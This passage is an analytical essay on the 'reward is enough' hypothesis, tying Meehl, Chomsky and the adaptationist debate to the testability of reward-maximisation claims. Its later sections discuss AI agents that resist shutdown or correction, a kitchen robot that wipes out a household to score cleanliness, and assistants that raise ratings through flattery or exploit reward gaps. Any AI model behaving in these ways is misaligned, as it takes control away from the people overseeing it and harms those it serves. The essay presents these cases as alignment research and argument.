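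The psychologist Paul Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), thought the law of effect had many difficulties but wasn't circular. A definition is circular if it relies on the word it defines, and a proof is circular if it assumes its conclusion. Neither applies to the statement that a reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the responses just before it. One can measure how often a rat turns right without any notion of reinforcement.

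Meehl admitted that this leaves people uncomfortable. Some stimulus follows every response, so if a response grows stronger, one can always call whatever followed it a reinforcer, and then the law seems to be true by definition. To show why it isn't, he imagined a Martian who has never needed or enjoyed anything, except perhaps knowledge, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze.

At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens when the rat turns right. The rat gets closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, and ends up in a box with knots in the wood. It is also nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and in front of a cup of sunflower seeds. By varying these one at a time with other rats, the Martian finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter most to rats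 that haven't eaten for a while.

So far this is a fact about one maze. The Martian then tries the seeds with other responses and finds that rats will also pull chains, press levers and roll marbles for them. Meehl called a reinforcer that strengthens every response the animal is able to learn "trans-situational", and he used the term to state two laws:

- The Weak Law of Effect: all reinforcers are trans-situational.
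- The Strong Law of Effect: every increase in a response through learning involves a trans-situational reinforcer.

Both laws can be tested. Someone could disprove the Weak Law by finding a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal can learn. They could disprove the Strong Law by finding a case of learning where no reinforcer that works for every learnable response is present, or by showing that the same learning happens without that reinforcer.

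Meehl compared this to physics. If force is defined as mass times acceleration, no physicist will see a mass accelerate without a force. But the definition doesn't settle where forces occur, and Hans Christian Ørsted had to discover that a wire carrying a current moves a compass needle. Sutton's "almost by definition" can be harmless in the same way. "A general reward maximiser is intelligent" is like the definition of force, while "staying fed in this forest takes memory" has to be discovered, as Ørsted's result was. The definition is misused only when someone offers it as evidence for a claim of the second kind.

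Meehl's remedy also applies to reward. A researcher who infers a reward from one behaviour should use it to predict a different one. This would make Sutton's answer about the lever testable. Meehl mentioned preliminary experiments by Wilse Webb in which the click of an empty food dispenser seemed to reinforce behaviour in rats that had never learned to associate it with food. He suggested that a rat in a dull box may be bored and like to make something happen. He thought this idea was hard to state precisely but still possible to confirm. If it is right, almost any mild change should reinforce the behaviour of an animal that has spent a long time in unchanging surroundings. If the animals at the lever preferred working because they were bored, they should go to the bowl more often when their cage is interesting.

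Ng and Russell's method allows the same kind of test in mathematical form. They suggested using it to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Many rewards will fit a squirrel's behaviour in one wood, including a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, so a good fit there proves little. The test is whether the inferred reward predicts what the squirrel does in another wood, with different trees and different animals stealing its food.

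Meehl admitted that the Strong Law is hard to refute when it is stated without amounts or times. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is also stated without them. In experiments on latent learning, rats explored a maze without food, apparently learning its layout, and their errors dropped sharply only once food appeared. This looks like learning without reinforcement, but because the drop came after a reinforcement, a defender could keep the Strong Law by adding an assumption about how early unrewarded runs speed up later learning.

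### Skinner outside the laboratory

The precedent critics cite most often is Noam Chomsky's attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to find the variables that control what people say. According to Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Skinner wanted to describe them entirely in terms such as stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation, which have a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments. Chomsky examined the book's examples to see what these terms meant when Skinner applied them to human speech.

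In the best-known example, which Roitblat retells, someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's analysis, some feature of the painting must have prompted the word, and someone must have rewarded the speaker for saying it when that feature was present before. But the speaker could have said "crooked" or "hideous", or suggested lunch, and for each remark one can suppose a different feature and a different past reward. A laboratory experimenter can point to the food pellet, but here the only evidence for the reward is the remark it is supposed to explain.

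Hanson raised a related difficulty with Sutton. A child says "we go to the store", the mother says "no, we *went* to the store", and the child answers "yes, we go". If the mother's approval is the reward, it isn't having much effect, and if the reward is something else, somebody has to find out what it is.

Silver and colleagues answer the comparison with behaviourism by saying that reinforcement learning allows internal state, which behaviourism does not. Glukhov disputes this account of behaviourism. He quotes Skinner as accepting that an organism acts as it does because of its current structure, most of which introspection cannot reach. On Glukhov's reading, even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but gave them a secondary role. He seems to be right about Skinner, but he goes too far in treating reinforcement learning as little more than behaviourism with better computing. Value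 functions and learned models are theories of what goes on inside the learner.

Appealing to internal state doesn't answer the charge of circularity, whoever is right about the history. In Chomsky's example, nobody can identify the reward independently of the behaviour, and attributing internal states to the speaker doesn't change that. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because hidden states can also be adjusted after the fact. A better answer is that in a reinforcement learning experiment, somebody writes the reward in code before the agent does anything. Skinner could likewise specify the reward in advance for his pigeons, but not for a visitor to a gallery. The hypothesis is therefore much easier to defend for artificial agents than for human conversation.

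Behaviourists never accepted Chomsky's verdict. Palmer (2006) says in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that Chomsky's later comments on Skinner's place in science show serious misunderstandings. Chomsky later said his target was behaviourist speculation about the mind in general, and that he picked Skinner's book because it was the most careful example. Even if he misread Skinner, explaining behaviour by reward still requires evidence for the reward besides the behaviour itself.

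### Adaptive stories

Biologists had a similar dispute over natural selection. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. They wrote that adaptationists divide an organism into traits and propose a story about how each one helps the organism. The only limit adaptationists accept on perfection is a trade-off between competing demands, so they count a trait's imperfections as adaptations too.

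The spandrels in the title are the roughly triangular spaces left where arches meet. The architect of St Mark's in Venice could not avoid them once he had chosen to build with arches. They were elaborately decorated later, and a visitor might suppose that he made them for that purpose. A trait can likewise be useful now without having arisen for that use. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Gould and Lewontin thought that limits on how organisms develop, and on what can evolve from what, are central to explaining traits.

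Roitblat borrows another of their examples, which shows how to refute such a story. Some scholars had explained Aztec human sacrifice as a response to a shortage of meat. If so, one would expect the Aztecs to use as much of each body as possible and to feed the hungry. Instead, privileged people who already had enough to eat ate only certain parts, and other protein was available. The explanation could be refuted because it named a specific benefit, which implied how people would behave.

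Silver and colleagues differ from typical adaptationists in proposing one goal for the whole animal rather than a purpose for each trait. But they go through the abilities one at a time and describe how each might increase reward, and for most of them they give no other evidence. Like the adaptationists, they also allow for trade-offs, since the agent has limited capacity and thinking uses resources. In the example of the ten holes, the squirrel that remembers and the one that forgets could each be maximising reward, depending on the resources memory requires. Unless somebody measures those requirements first, either behaviour would count as confirming the hypothesis.

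Spandrels also suggest a possible counterexample. Suppose that human musical ability is a by-product of hearing and speech, and that it has never brought anyone any reward. We would still count it as part of human intelligence, but it would not serve the maximisation of reward. Since the hypothesis covers all abilities, one such case would refute it, unless its defenders stretched "subserving" to include by-products. In machines, an ability might be a by-product of the network's architecture or training data.

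Some biologists thought the criticism of adaptationism was unfair. Queller (1995) parodied Gould and Lewontin's title in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* and criticised their "rhetorical programme". An adaptive story isn't false just because it is a story, and some of the ones about squirrels are very likely true. But they need the same kind of check that refuted the one about the Aztecs.

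### A definition, an explanation and a forecast

People who argue over whether the claim is testable are often reading it in different ways.

**As a definition**, the claim means that intelligence is a general ability to maximise reward. No observation could count against this, but we can still ask whether it is a good definition, for instance whether it classifies cases sensibly. McCarthy would have been uneasy about it because he cared how a system reached its goal. People can adopt the definition if they find it useful, but doing so doesn't establish anything about squirrels or machines.

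**As an explanation**, the claim says that animals and machines have their abilities because getting high reward in their environments requires them. Several findings would count against this. Researchers might remove an ability and find that the agent still gets as much reward. They might find an agent that gets high reward without an ability that supporters had said its environment demands. Or they might find that each new ability needs a new reward to explain it, which would contradict the claim that one reward accounts for many abilities.

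The claim is circular if a "rich" environment is defined as one where high reward requires many abilities. No experiment could then refute it, because any environment where an agent got high reward with few abilities would not count as rich. To make the claim testable, a supporter has to measure richness in some other way, such as by how many kinds of object the environment contains, how often its rules change or how many other agents live in it. An experiment could then test whether high reward takes more abilities as those numbers go up.

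**As a forecast**, the claim is the learning conjecture, which has the form of a statement about existence:

$$\exists A \; \exists E \; \exists T : \text{algorithm } A \text{, after time } T \text{ in environment } E \text{, is generally intelligent}$$

A single success would prove the forecast, but to refute it, someone would have to show that every algorithm fails in every environment, however long it runs. No agent's failure could refute it, because a supporter can always say that success needs a richer environment, more time or one of the "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms" that Silver and colleagues allow for.

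The forecast can still be useful. "There is a cure for this disease" has the same form, and it can be a good reason to look for one. But because of this form, the lack of a refutation so far does not count in the forecast's favour.

Failures can still make the forecast less likely if someone has said how likely success should be. Suppose a supporter says that each new environment of a certain size has a 30% chance of producing broad abilities if the conjecture is true, and no chance if it is false. Ten independent failures in a row would then have a probability of $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$ if the conjecture were true and 1 if it were false, so someone who began at even odds should end up giving the conjecture less than a 3% chance. Silver and colleagues give no figure for the chance of success, and without one we would learn very little from the same ten failures.

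Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, answered Roitblat differently. He wrote that he has seen many arguments that neural networks are in principle unable to do something, and that in time the networks have always done it. This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks the forecast can be ruled out on conceptual grounds, but it has no bearing on whether the explanation is circular. Even if a machine became generally intelligent by maximising reward, that wouldn't show that a squirrel's memory or a person's taste in paintings exists for the sake of reward.

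### Tests with the reward fixed in advance

To test the explanation fairly, researchers would write down the reward, a list of abilities and a way to measure each ability before training an agent. They would then measure the abilities on separate tasks that bring the agent no reward, rather than infer them from its score. A high score can be misleading, as with the *Pong* agents, which scored well without following the ball in the way observers assumed.

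One such test is to enrich the environment without changing the reward. The ten-hole example can serve as a small version if the designer deducts 1 per nut for the use of memory. Memory was worth $5(1-p)$ per nut in that example, where $p$ is the chance that the nut is in the first hole, so it is now worth using only if $5(1-p) > 1$, or $p < 0.8$. The explanation therefore predicts that, as the researchers lower $p$ from one run to the next, successful agents will start to use memory at about 0.8.

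Each way of failing would mean something different. If the agents maintain memory even at $p = 0.95$, where it lowers their net reward by 0.75 per nut, then something other than reward is keeping it there, as with a spandrel. If they never learn to use memory at $p = 0.5$, where it would raise their net reward per nut from 1.5 to 3, then the learning algorithm has failed. That wouldn't count against the explanation, because these agents are not getting high reward. But if many algorithms failed in this way, even with more training, that would count against the learning conjecture.

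In a larger environment nobody could calculate the threshold, but researchers could estimate it by training some agents with a memory and some without, then comparing each group's best scores. The difference is a rough estimate of how much an agent needs memory in that environment. It could be too high if the agents without memory would have done better with more training.

Another test is to change the reward but keep the environment the same. Researchers could train three groups of agents in the same forest with the same algorithm, rewarding one for collecting nuts, another for collecting pebbles and the third for keeping warm. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so the three groups should differ little in what they can do. If the pebble collectors could navigate but not remember, and the nut collectors could remember but not navigate, that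 part of the claim would be wrong for that forest, though each group's abilities might still serve its own reward.

Agents given Ng and Russell's constant reward would make a good control group. They would get the same reward whatever they did, so they would have no reason to prefer one action to another. If they still learned to recognise nuts, perhaps because their designers had also trained them to predict what they would see next, the nut collectors' ability to recognise nuts would be poor evidence that reward had produced it.

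## Who chooses the reward?

Someone or something determines what an agent is rewarded for. DeepMind's programmers did this for AlphaZero, and natural selection made hunger unpleasant for squirrels. Singh, Lewis and Barto pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning doesn't specify the source of rewards. Critics of *Reward is enough* therefore object that if an agent becomes intelligent only when someone has chosen its reward well, part of the explanation of its intelligence lies outside the agent, with whoever chose the reward.

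If correct, the objection weakens both of the article's claims. The reward-is-enough hypothesis would be incomplete, because it would explain a squirrel's memory by a reward without explaining the reward itself. The learning conjecture would depend on engineers finding the right reward, which might be as hard as designing the abilities one at a time.

Silver and colleagues say the choice of reward matters much less than people think. They suggest that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the nature of the reward, because an agent in a world as complex as ours needs intelligence to maximise almost any reward.

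### Round pebbles

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, the agent may need to tell round pebbles from other stones, pick them up, find its way to pebble beaches and store what it collects. It could get more reward by learning how waves and tides move pebbles, using tools and vehicles, or persuading people to help. It could also quarry rock and shape new pebbles, invent technology for the purpose, or found a corporation that collects pebbles. Language and engineering would both increase the agent's reward, although nobody designed the reward to produce them.

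The example is a good one, but it depends on a choice that is easy to miss: how much to discount later rewards. Suppose the agent can either pick up 10 pebbles a minute by hand or spend a year building a machine that makes 1,000 a minute, collecting nothing in the meantime. If only the total counts, the machine overtakes picking by hand within four days of starting up. If each day of delay takes 1% off the value of a pebble, the machine is still worth about two and a half times as much as picking by hand. At 2% a day it is worth about a sixteenth as much, so the best policy is to keep picking by hand and never learn any engineering.

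The three cases have the same beach and the same +1, and differ only in the discount, which is part of the objective that somebody has to set.

The reward also has no upper limit. If it gave +1 for the first pebble and nothing afterwards, the agent could stop after finding one. Hunger has a limit too, since a squirrel can't be more than full, but it keeps coming back. Rewards that produce a wide range of abilities seem to need to be either unlimited or recurring, so that there is always more to gain by getting better.

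### Rewards that demand almost nothing

Some rewards lack any such feature. An agent that gets +1 for every step at which it stays still can do perfectly well in a quiet room by doing nothing. (In a forest full of predators it might have to defend its spot first, so even here the environment matters.)

If an agent's life never ends, every behaviour maximises a constant reward equally well. But if the agent can die, and reward stops at death, a constant +1 per step rewards staying alive, which Silver and colleagues list among the rewards that would give a squirrel its abilities. If the constant is −1 instead, the agent maximises reward by dying as soon as possible.

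A handful of dull rewards shows that not every reward will do, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, who claim only that many will. But "many" is vague until somebody says how to count rewards.

### What most rewards have in common

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define what it means for a pattern to hold for "most" rewards. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and the reward assigns a fixed number to each state. Shuffling a reward assigns the same numbers to different states. A pattern holds for most rewards if, for every starting reward, at least as many of its shuffled versions fit the pattern as go against it.

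For example, an agent might face a fork in a corridor, where the left branch leads to one room and the right branch leads to a hall with three rooms. Once the agent enters a room it stays there forever, and only its long-run average reward counts. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 4 is on the right. Turning right is therefore optimal in three-quarters of the arrangements, only because it leads to more rooms.

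Their main theorem generalises this from rooms to long-run outcomes, meaning the states an agent keeps visiting once it has settled down. Suppose there are two sets of outcomes, and relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the outcomes in these two sets share no states with the outcomes outside them, then for most rewards, in the sense above, an agent that maximises its average reward does at least as well by ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

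Being switched off is like entering the room on the left, because the agent then stays in one state for ever. So if the agent could instead settle in several other states, most rewards make it optimal to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*. They keep the game's rules but vary the reward, and show that most rewards make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of those rewards are nothing like the game's score.

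They call this tendency "power-seeking", and define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ when the reward is $R$ and the discount per step is $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3.

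The theorem gives the hypothesis some support. If most rewards make it worth staying alive and keeping options open, then agents with very different rewards will share some subgoals, and in a dangerous forest those subgoals may take perception, memory and planning. But the theorem covers only the claim that agents share subgoals. It doesn't address whether achieving them takes intelligence, which is the Demand premise again, and keeping options open by turning right at a fork doesn't take much.

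The first half has limits as well. The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to apply to trained agents but haven't proved it, and an agent that has never explored the right branch has no reason to prefer it. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the very long run. Their results for every discount rate require stricter symmetries in the environment. An agent that maximises only the reward from its next step has no general reason to prefer the branch with more rooms.

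The counting is also open to question because it gives every shuffled version of a reward equal weight, while people don't choose rewards at random. A designer who wants a robot to switch itself off at night can choose one of the minority of rewards that make this optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that some versions are more likely than others in practice, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad power-seeking.

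If many rewards produce a capable agent, a badly chosen reward will often produce one too, and the agent may not show the incompetence that would warn its designers. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that are optimal for average reward would generally stop people from switching them off, if they physically could.

### The best reward for a limited agent

The choice of reward can matter a great deal for real agents, which have short lives and learn imperfectly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues formulated this choice as a mathematical problem. Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, which cites the 2010 paper when it notes that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal the agent is meant to serve.

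They separate the reward $r$ that the agent learns from and the fitness $F$ by which somebody outside judges its whole life. For a given agent $A$, the best reward is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

To find this reward, one tests candidates $r$ from the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of rewards the agent can use. For each candidate, one draws many environments $E$ from the distribution $P$ of environments the agent might be born into. In each environment, the agent lives and learns from $r$, and one scores its history $h$ with $F$. One then keeps the reward whose agents had the highest average fitness. The agent's search for a good policy during its life is therefore nested inside a search for a reward that gives agents high fitness.

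The obvious candidate for $r$ is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of worms eaten, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each worm it eats and 0 otherwise. This reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}_A$, so the best reward in $\mathcal{R}_A$ does at least as well, though it might seem strange that any reward could do better.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. It plans with a learned model of its world, which predicts what comes next from the bird's current observation alone. That observation isn't enough here, because remembering which corridors it recently visited would help the bird rule out some locations for the worm.

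The researchers considered rewards made of two parts, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty part is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. They varied the weight on each part and counted the worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 environments.

| Reward the bird learns from | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
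|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its whole life. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. A bird that wandered at random did far better, and the bird rewarded mostly for novelty ate about one worm every 24 steps. Its model was just as wrong, but the novelty reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor. It still needed some reward for eating, or it would have had little reason to eat the worms it found.

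The best reward differs from fitness because it makes up for what the agent lacks. A bird that could remember where it had been and use that memory could plan a tour of the corridors with worms as its only reward. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who made a similar point about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but people without that understanding do better if they also want intermediate things such as food and sex.

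Engineers sometimes add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing the best policy. These would not be enough for the bird, because the best plan it can make from its faulty model gets it stuck. A useful reward has to change what the bird is trying to do, and has to last for the bird's whole life.

These results are evidence against the easier reading of the learning conjecture, on which engineers can pick a simple reward and leave the rest to learning. The same agent in the same environment ate about 376 times as many worms with one reward as with another. The results don't count against the hypothesis, because it concerns what high reward requires and the worm-seeking bird never got high reward. A defender can also say that the conjecture is about powerful agents, and that more powerful agents need less help from their reward. That seems right, but it means that any claim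 about how robust intelligence is to the choice of reward must also specify how powerful the agent is.

The researchers also helped the search by choosing the novelty feature, because they expected exploration to be useful. The computer only had to balance two weights. If the researchers had chosen a feature for facing north instead, the search could not have produced a reward for novelty.

### Evolution as the chooser

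Singh and colleagues meant $F$ to stand for reproductive success, with evolution doing the outer search. On this account, evolution builds in rewards for what is useful in nearly every environment, and each animal learns the details of its own environment. Their other experiment had two boxes in a larger grid, with food that appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. Of the 54,000 rewards they tried, the best favoured opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks a good deal like play, and so they already knew what to do when the food arrived.

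Animals seem to have rewards of this sort. Singh and colleagues describe findings that hungry rats will, in some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that exploration leads to food. These findings give some support to Sutton's appeal to intrinsic motivation in answer to Hanson's case of the lever-pressing animals, although he would still need to show that it explains those animals' behaviour.

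Silver and colleagues use the same two layers. They suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult's. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) goes further and finds the hypothesis scientifically sound if survival counts as the ultimate reward. That conclusion is hasty, because an animal doesn't receive a number at each step that measures its reproductive success, and an animal that dies without offspring can't learn from that outcome. An animal can at most maximise its internal reward, which it has because of how its species evolved.

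For animals, the objection is correct but does little to weaken the hypothesis. Part of the explanation lies outside the agent, in natural selection, which biologists understand fairly well and which requires no intelligence. The objection would be more serious if that part were another mind, because the hypothesis would then explain one intelligence by relying on another.

It is harder to say what inside an animal plays the part of reward, or whether there is only one such thing. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that people want reward to be both a simple, inborn signal that can drive learning and what the animal is ultimately trying to get, but that nothing in an animal seems able to be both.

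The first job is the one in the standard equation for learning a value function,

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value the animal expected from its situation, $V(s')$ is the value of the situation that followed, and $\delta$ is how far the outcome beat expectations. A mouse hears a sound that means nothing to it and then finds cheese. If the cheese gives $r = 1$ and the mouse expected nothing before or after, $\delta$ is 1, and the mouse learns to value the sound.

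De Font-Reaulx considers two familiar accounts of reward. On the first, which he calls nativism, reward is an inborn signal triggered by things like rich food, sex and injury. If this is right, science and love are only means of triggering more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them directly. People mostly regard such behaviour as a disorder. On the second account, reward is the achievement of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. But acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. This regress raises the question of who chooses the reward within a single mind.

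His own proposal is that the inborn signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that the mind tries to maximise that quantity rather than the signal. He compares this to vision, where the image on the retina is evidence of an object's distance but isn't the distance itself. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before eating it produces any new signal. Someone who knew that a button produced the signal artificially could discount the signal, as people discount an optical illusion.

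If this is right, the hypothesis needs rewording for animals, because their abilities would serve basic value and not the reward signal. The question of who or what does the choosing would remain, though. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. The mind also needs a starting assumption about how signals bear on basic value, which presumably comes from evolution. He grants that if a signal misleads systematically, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the animal's estimates may never become correct.

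### The clean kitchen

For machines, a person chooses the reward, and people can choose badly. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, perhaps judged by an occasional human inspection. They say it would presumably need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and remember where they go. It would also need language to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

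Glukhov replies, "No, it must not." The robot could instead destroy everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family, and the kitchen would stay clean. To prevent this, a designer has to add rules and check them again whenever the family gets a new pet or has a child. Whether the rules go into the reward or the environment, an intelligent human outside the robot has to supply them. TechTalks gives a milder example, in which removing all the food would make a kitchen cleaner but the people who use it might not be happy.

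The usual reply is that this objection is to the robot's goal, not its intelligence. A machine that could overcome a whole family, and whatever help they called, would need considerable perception, planning and social skill. Silver and colleagues say that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal, meaning that one can vary without the other. A robot that skilfully pursues a terrible goal is consistent with both of their claims.

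I think this reply succeeds against most of Glukhov's example, but not all of it.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every hour the kitchen is clean. It might earn 20 a day by tidying up after a family, but it would earn 24 by getting rid of them. Its environment would then be simpler, and language, social skill and a memory of where the spoons go would no longer help it earn reward. Rewards for the absence of something, such as mess or pain, seem especially open to this problem. A robot rewarded for collecting pebbles has less to gain from emptying the world, because more pebbles always bring more reward.

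Glukhov also finds it absurd to hope that a robot could learn by trial and error not to kill. This bears on the learning conjecture, because an agent that learns only from its own mistakes has to make a mistake before it can learn from it, and some mistakes are too serious to make even once. Silver and colleagues allow for inborn knowledge in the similar case of a gazelle that has to run from the first lion it meets, but somebody has to put such knowledge into a kitchen robot.

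### Rewards that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose a way to reduce how much a designer has to get right in advance. They first object to rewards based on a person's judgement of an answer nobody has tried. An expert who marks a cake recipe by reading it can't reward it for being better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards, such as whether people who ate the cake liked it.

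They repeat that one grounded reward, pursued well enough, might be sufficient for broad intelligence. But they accept that a single fixed reward would not give people an assistant they could direct towards whatever they happened to want. Their proposal therefore lets the reward change:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and its observations of the world, and outputs a single number, the reward. For fitness, it might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. For learning Spanish, it might use exam results.
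3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that number.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, so that it selects or combines the measurements differently.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback above and the measurements below. It has the same structure as the equation of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness $F$ and the network's output in place of the internal reward $r$. A small amount of human feedback can then steer a large amount of learning. They suggest that if an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They don't claim that this approach guarantees good results.

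The comparison with evolution also shows a weakness in the outer search, which works only if the agent can't easily influence the judge. A squirrel can't use persuasion to affect natural selection, but an assistant talks to its user every day. It could raise the user's reported satisfaction by improving their fitness, flattering them, or persuading them that they are fitter than they are.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. His criticism is compatible with the learning conjecture and becomes more urgent if the conjecture is true.

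Byrnes describes "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers watch what an agent does, change the training when it misbehaves, and try again. In the discussion under his essay, he says he expects this to keep working for systems like OpenAI's o3, because developers can penalise lying as readily as they reward correct answers. He expects it to eventually fail for agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. Silver and Sutton's fourth step is a version of this loop. It works only if the user notices that something is wrong and the agent leaves the user able to correct it. Turner and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the second condition will hold, at least for optimal agents. Being corrected, like being switched off, can prevent an agent from reaching outcomes that its current reward favours.

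In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that designers write the rewards of reinforcement learning agents in code rather than natural language, so he expects agents to go back to exploiting the gap between what the code rewards and what its designers meant. This applies less directly to Silver and Sutton's proposal, where the network's output can depend on the user's words. But the agent still maximises that output, and a network that interprets "improve my fitness" correctly in familiar cases may give a high number to something strange that the agent discovers later.

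Byrnes would look for a better reward in human nature. He thinks people have inborn drives, including one to feel liked and admired, and that evolution could deal with harmful shortcuts by editing those drives. On his view, a prisoner who endures torture to protect a secret isn't acting against reward, because the admiration of comrades is a reward that can outweigh the pain. The problem with this explanation is that the drives could explain either choice afterwards. He suggests that understanding human social instincts would help people build AI with similar ones, though he says this isn't a complete plan. One commenter asked what would happen if an AI changed its circumstances faster than people could edit its reward. Byrnes answered that people might accept the process without knowing where it would lead, as they do when they leave the future to their children. The commenter replied that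 this is acceptable only as long as the next generation can't do anything irreversible.

Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the reward is learned, so nobody has to define fitness, but somebody still decides which measurements the network can read, whose satisfaction counts and when to ask. An assistant whose user rates it after every workout may learn to suggest easy ones, while one rated once a year may learn to suggest hard ones. Another learned system could make these decisions, but it would need a standard of its own. For animals, this series ends with natural selection, which nobody directs, while for machines it ends with the people who build them, who can specify less but must still specify something.

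## Who chooses the environment?

Before an agent can learn, somebody has to choose its environment as well as its reward. The environment is the larger choice, because Silver and colleagues define it as everything except the decision-maker. That includes the agent's eyes or cameras and its muscles or motors, so whoever chooses the environment also chooses what the agent can observe and do.

| Part of the environment | What settles it for a child | What settles it for a machine |
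|---|---|---|
| Body and senses | Evolution | Engineers, who choose the cameras, motors or keyboard |
| Possible actions | The body | Engineers, who write the list of commands |
| Other agents | Family and neighbours | Engineers, who choose the opponents, users or copies of the agent |
| Teachers and libraries | The surrounding culture | Engineers, who decide what the agent may read and whom it may ask |
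| Source of reward | Inborn drives | Code, or people whom the engineers ask for ratings |

Choosing the environment includes choosing the goal. Legg and Hutter observed that the environment determines when rewards arrive, so anyone who wants to test an agent in a particular way only has to define an environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives the examples of an environment that rewards a machine for translating documents and one that rewards it for analysing how proteins fold.

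If the environment includes the reward, and somebody may choose the environment freely, "reward is enough" comes close to "the right environment is enough". This doesn't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which always concerned an agent in an environment. But reward may explain less than the title suggests. As with the nut in one of ten holes, a full account of why squirrels have memories would be mostly about winters, trees and thieves, and only briefly about hunger.

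### Where the agent stops

The definition also requires someone to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises Legg and Hutter's framework for assuming that the two are clearly distinct and that the environment exists in advance. It adds that an environment doesn't really give rewards, because how good a state of the world is for an agent depends on the agent's goals and condition. A nut, for example, is worth much more to a hungry squirrel than to a full one.

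Silver and colleagues can treat the squirrel's hunger as part of its body, and its body as part of the environment. Deciding where the body ends is harder. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, points out that a human body includes the brain. If a person is their body, and the body is part of the environment, nothing is left to be the agent, unless the mind is separate from the body, which is a controversial view.

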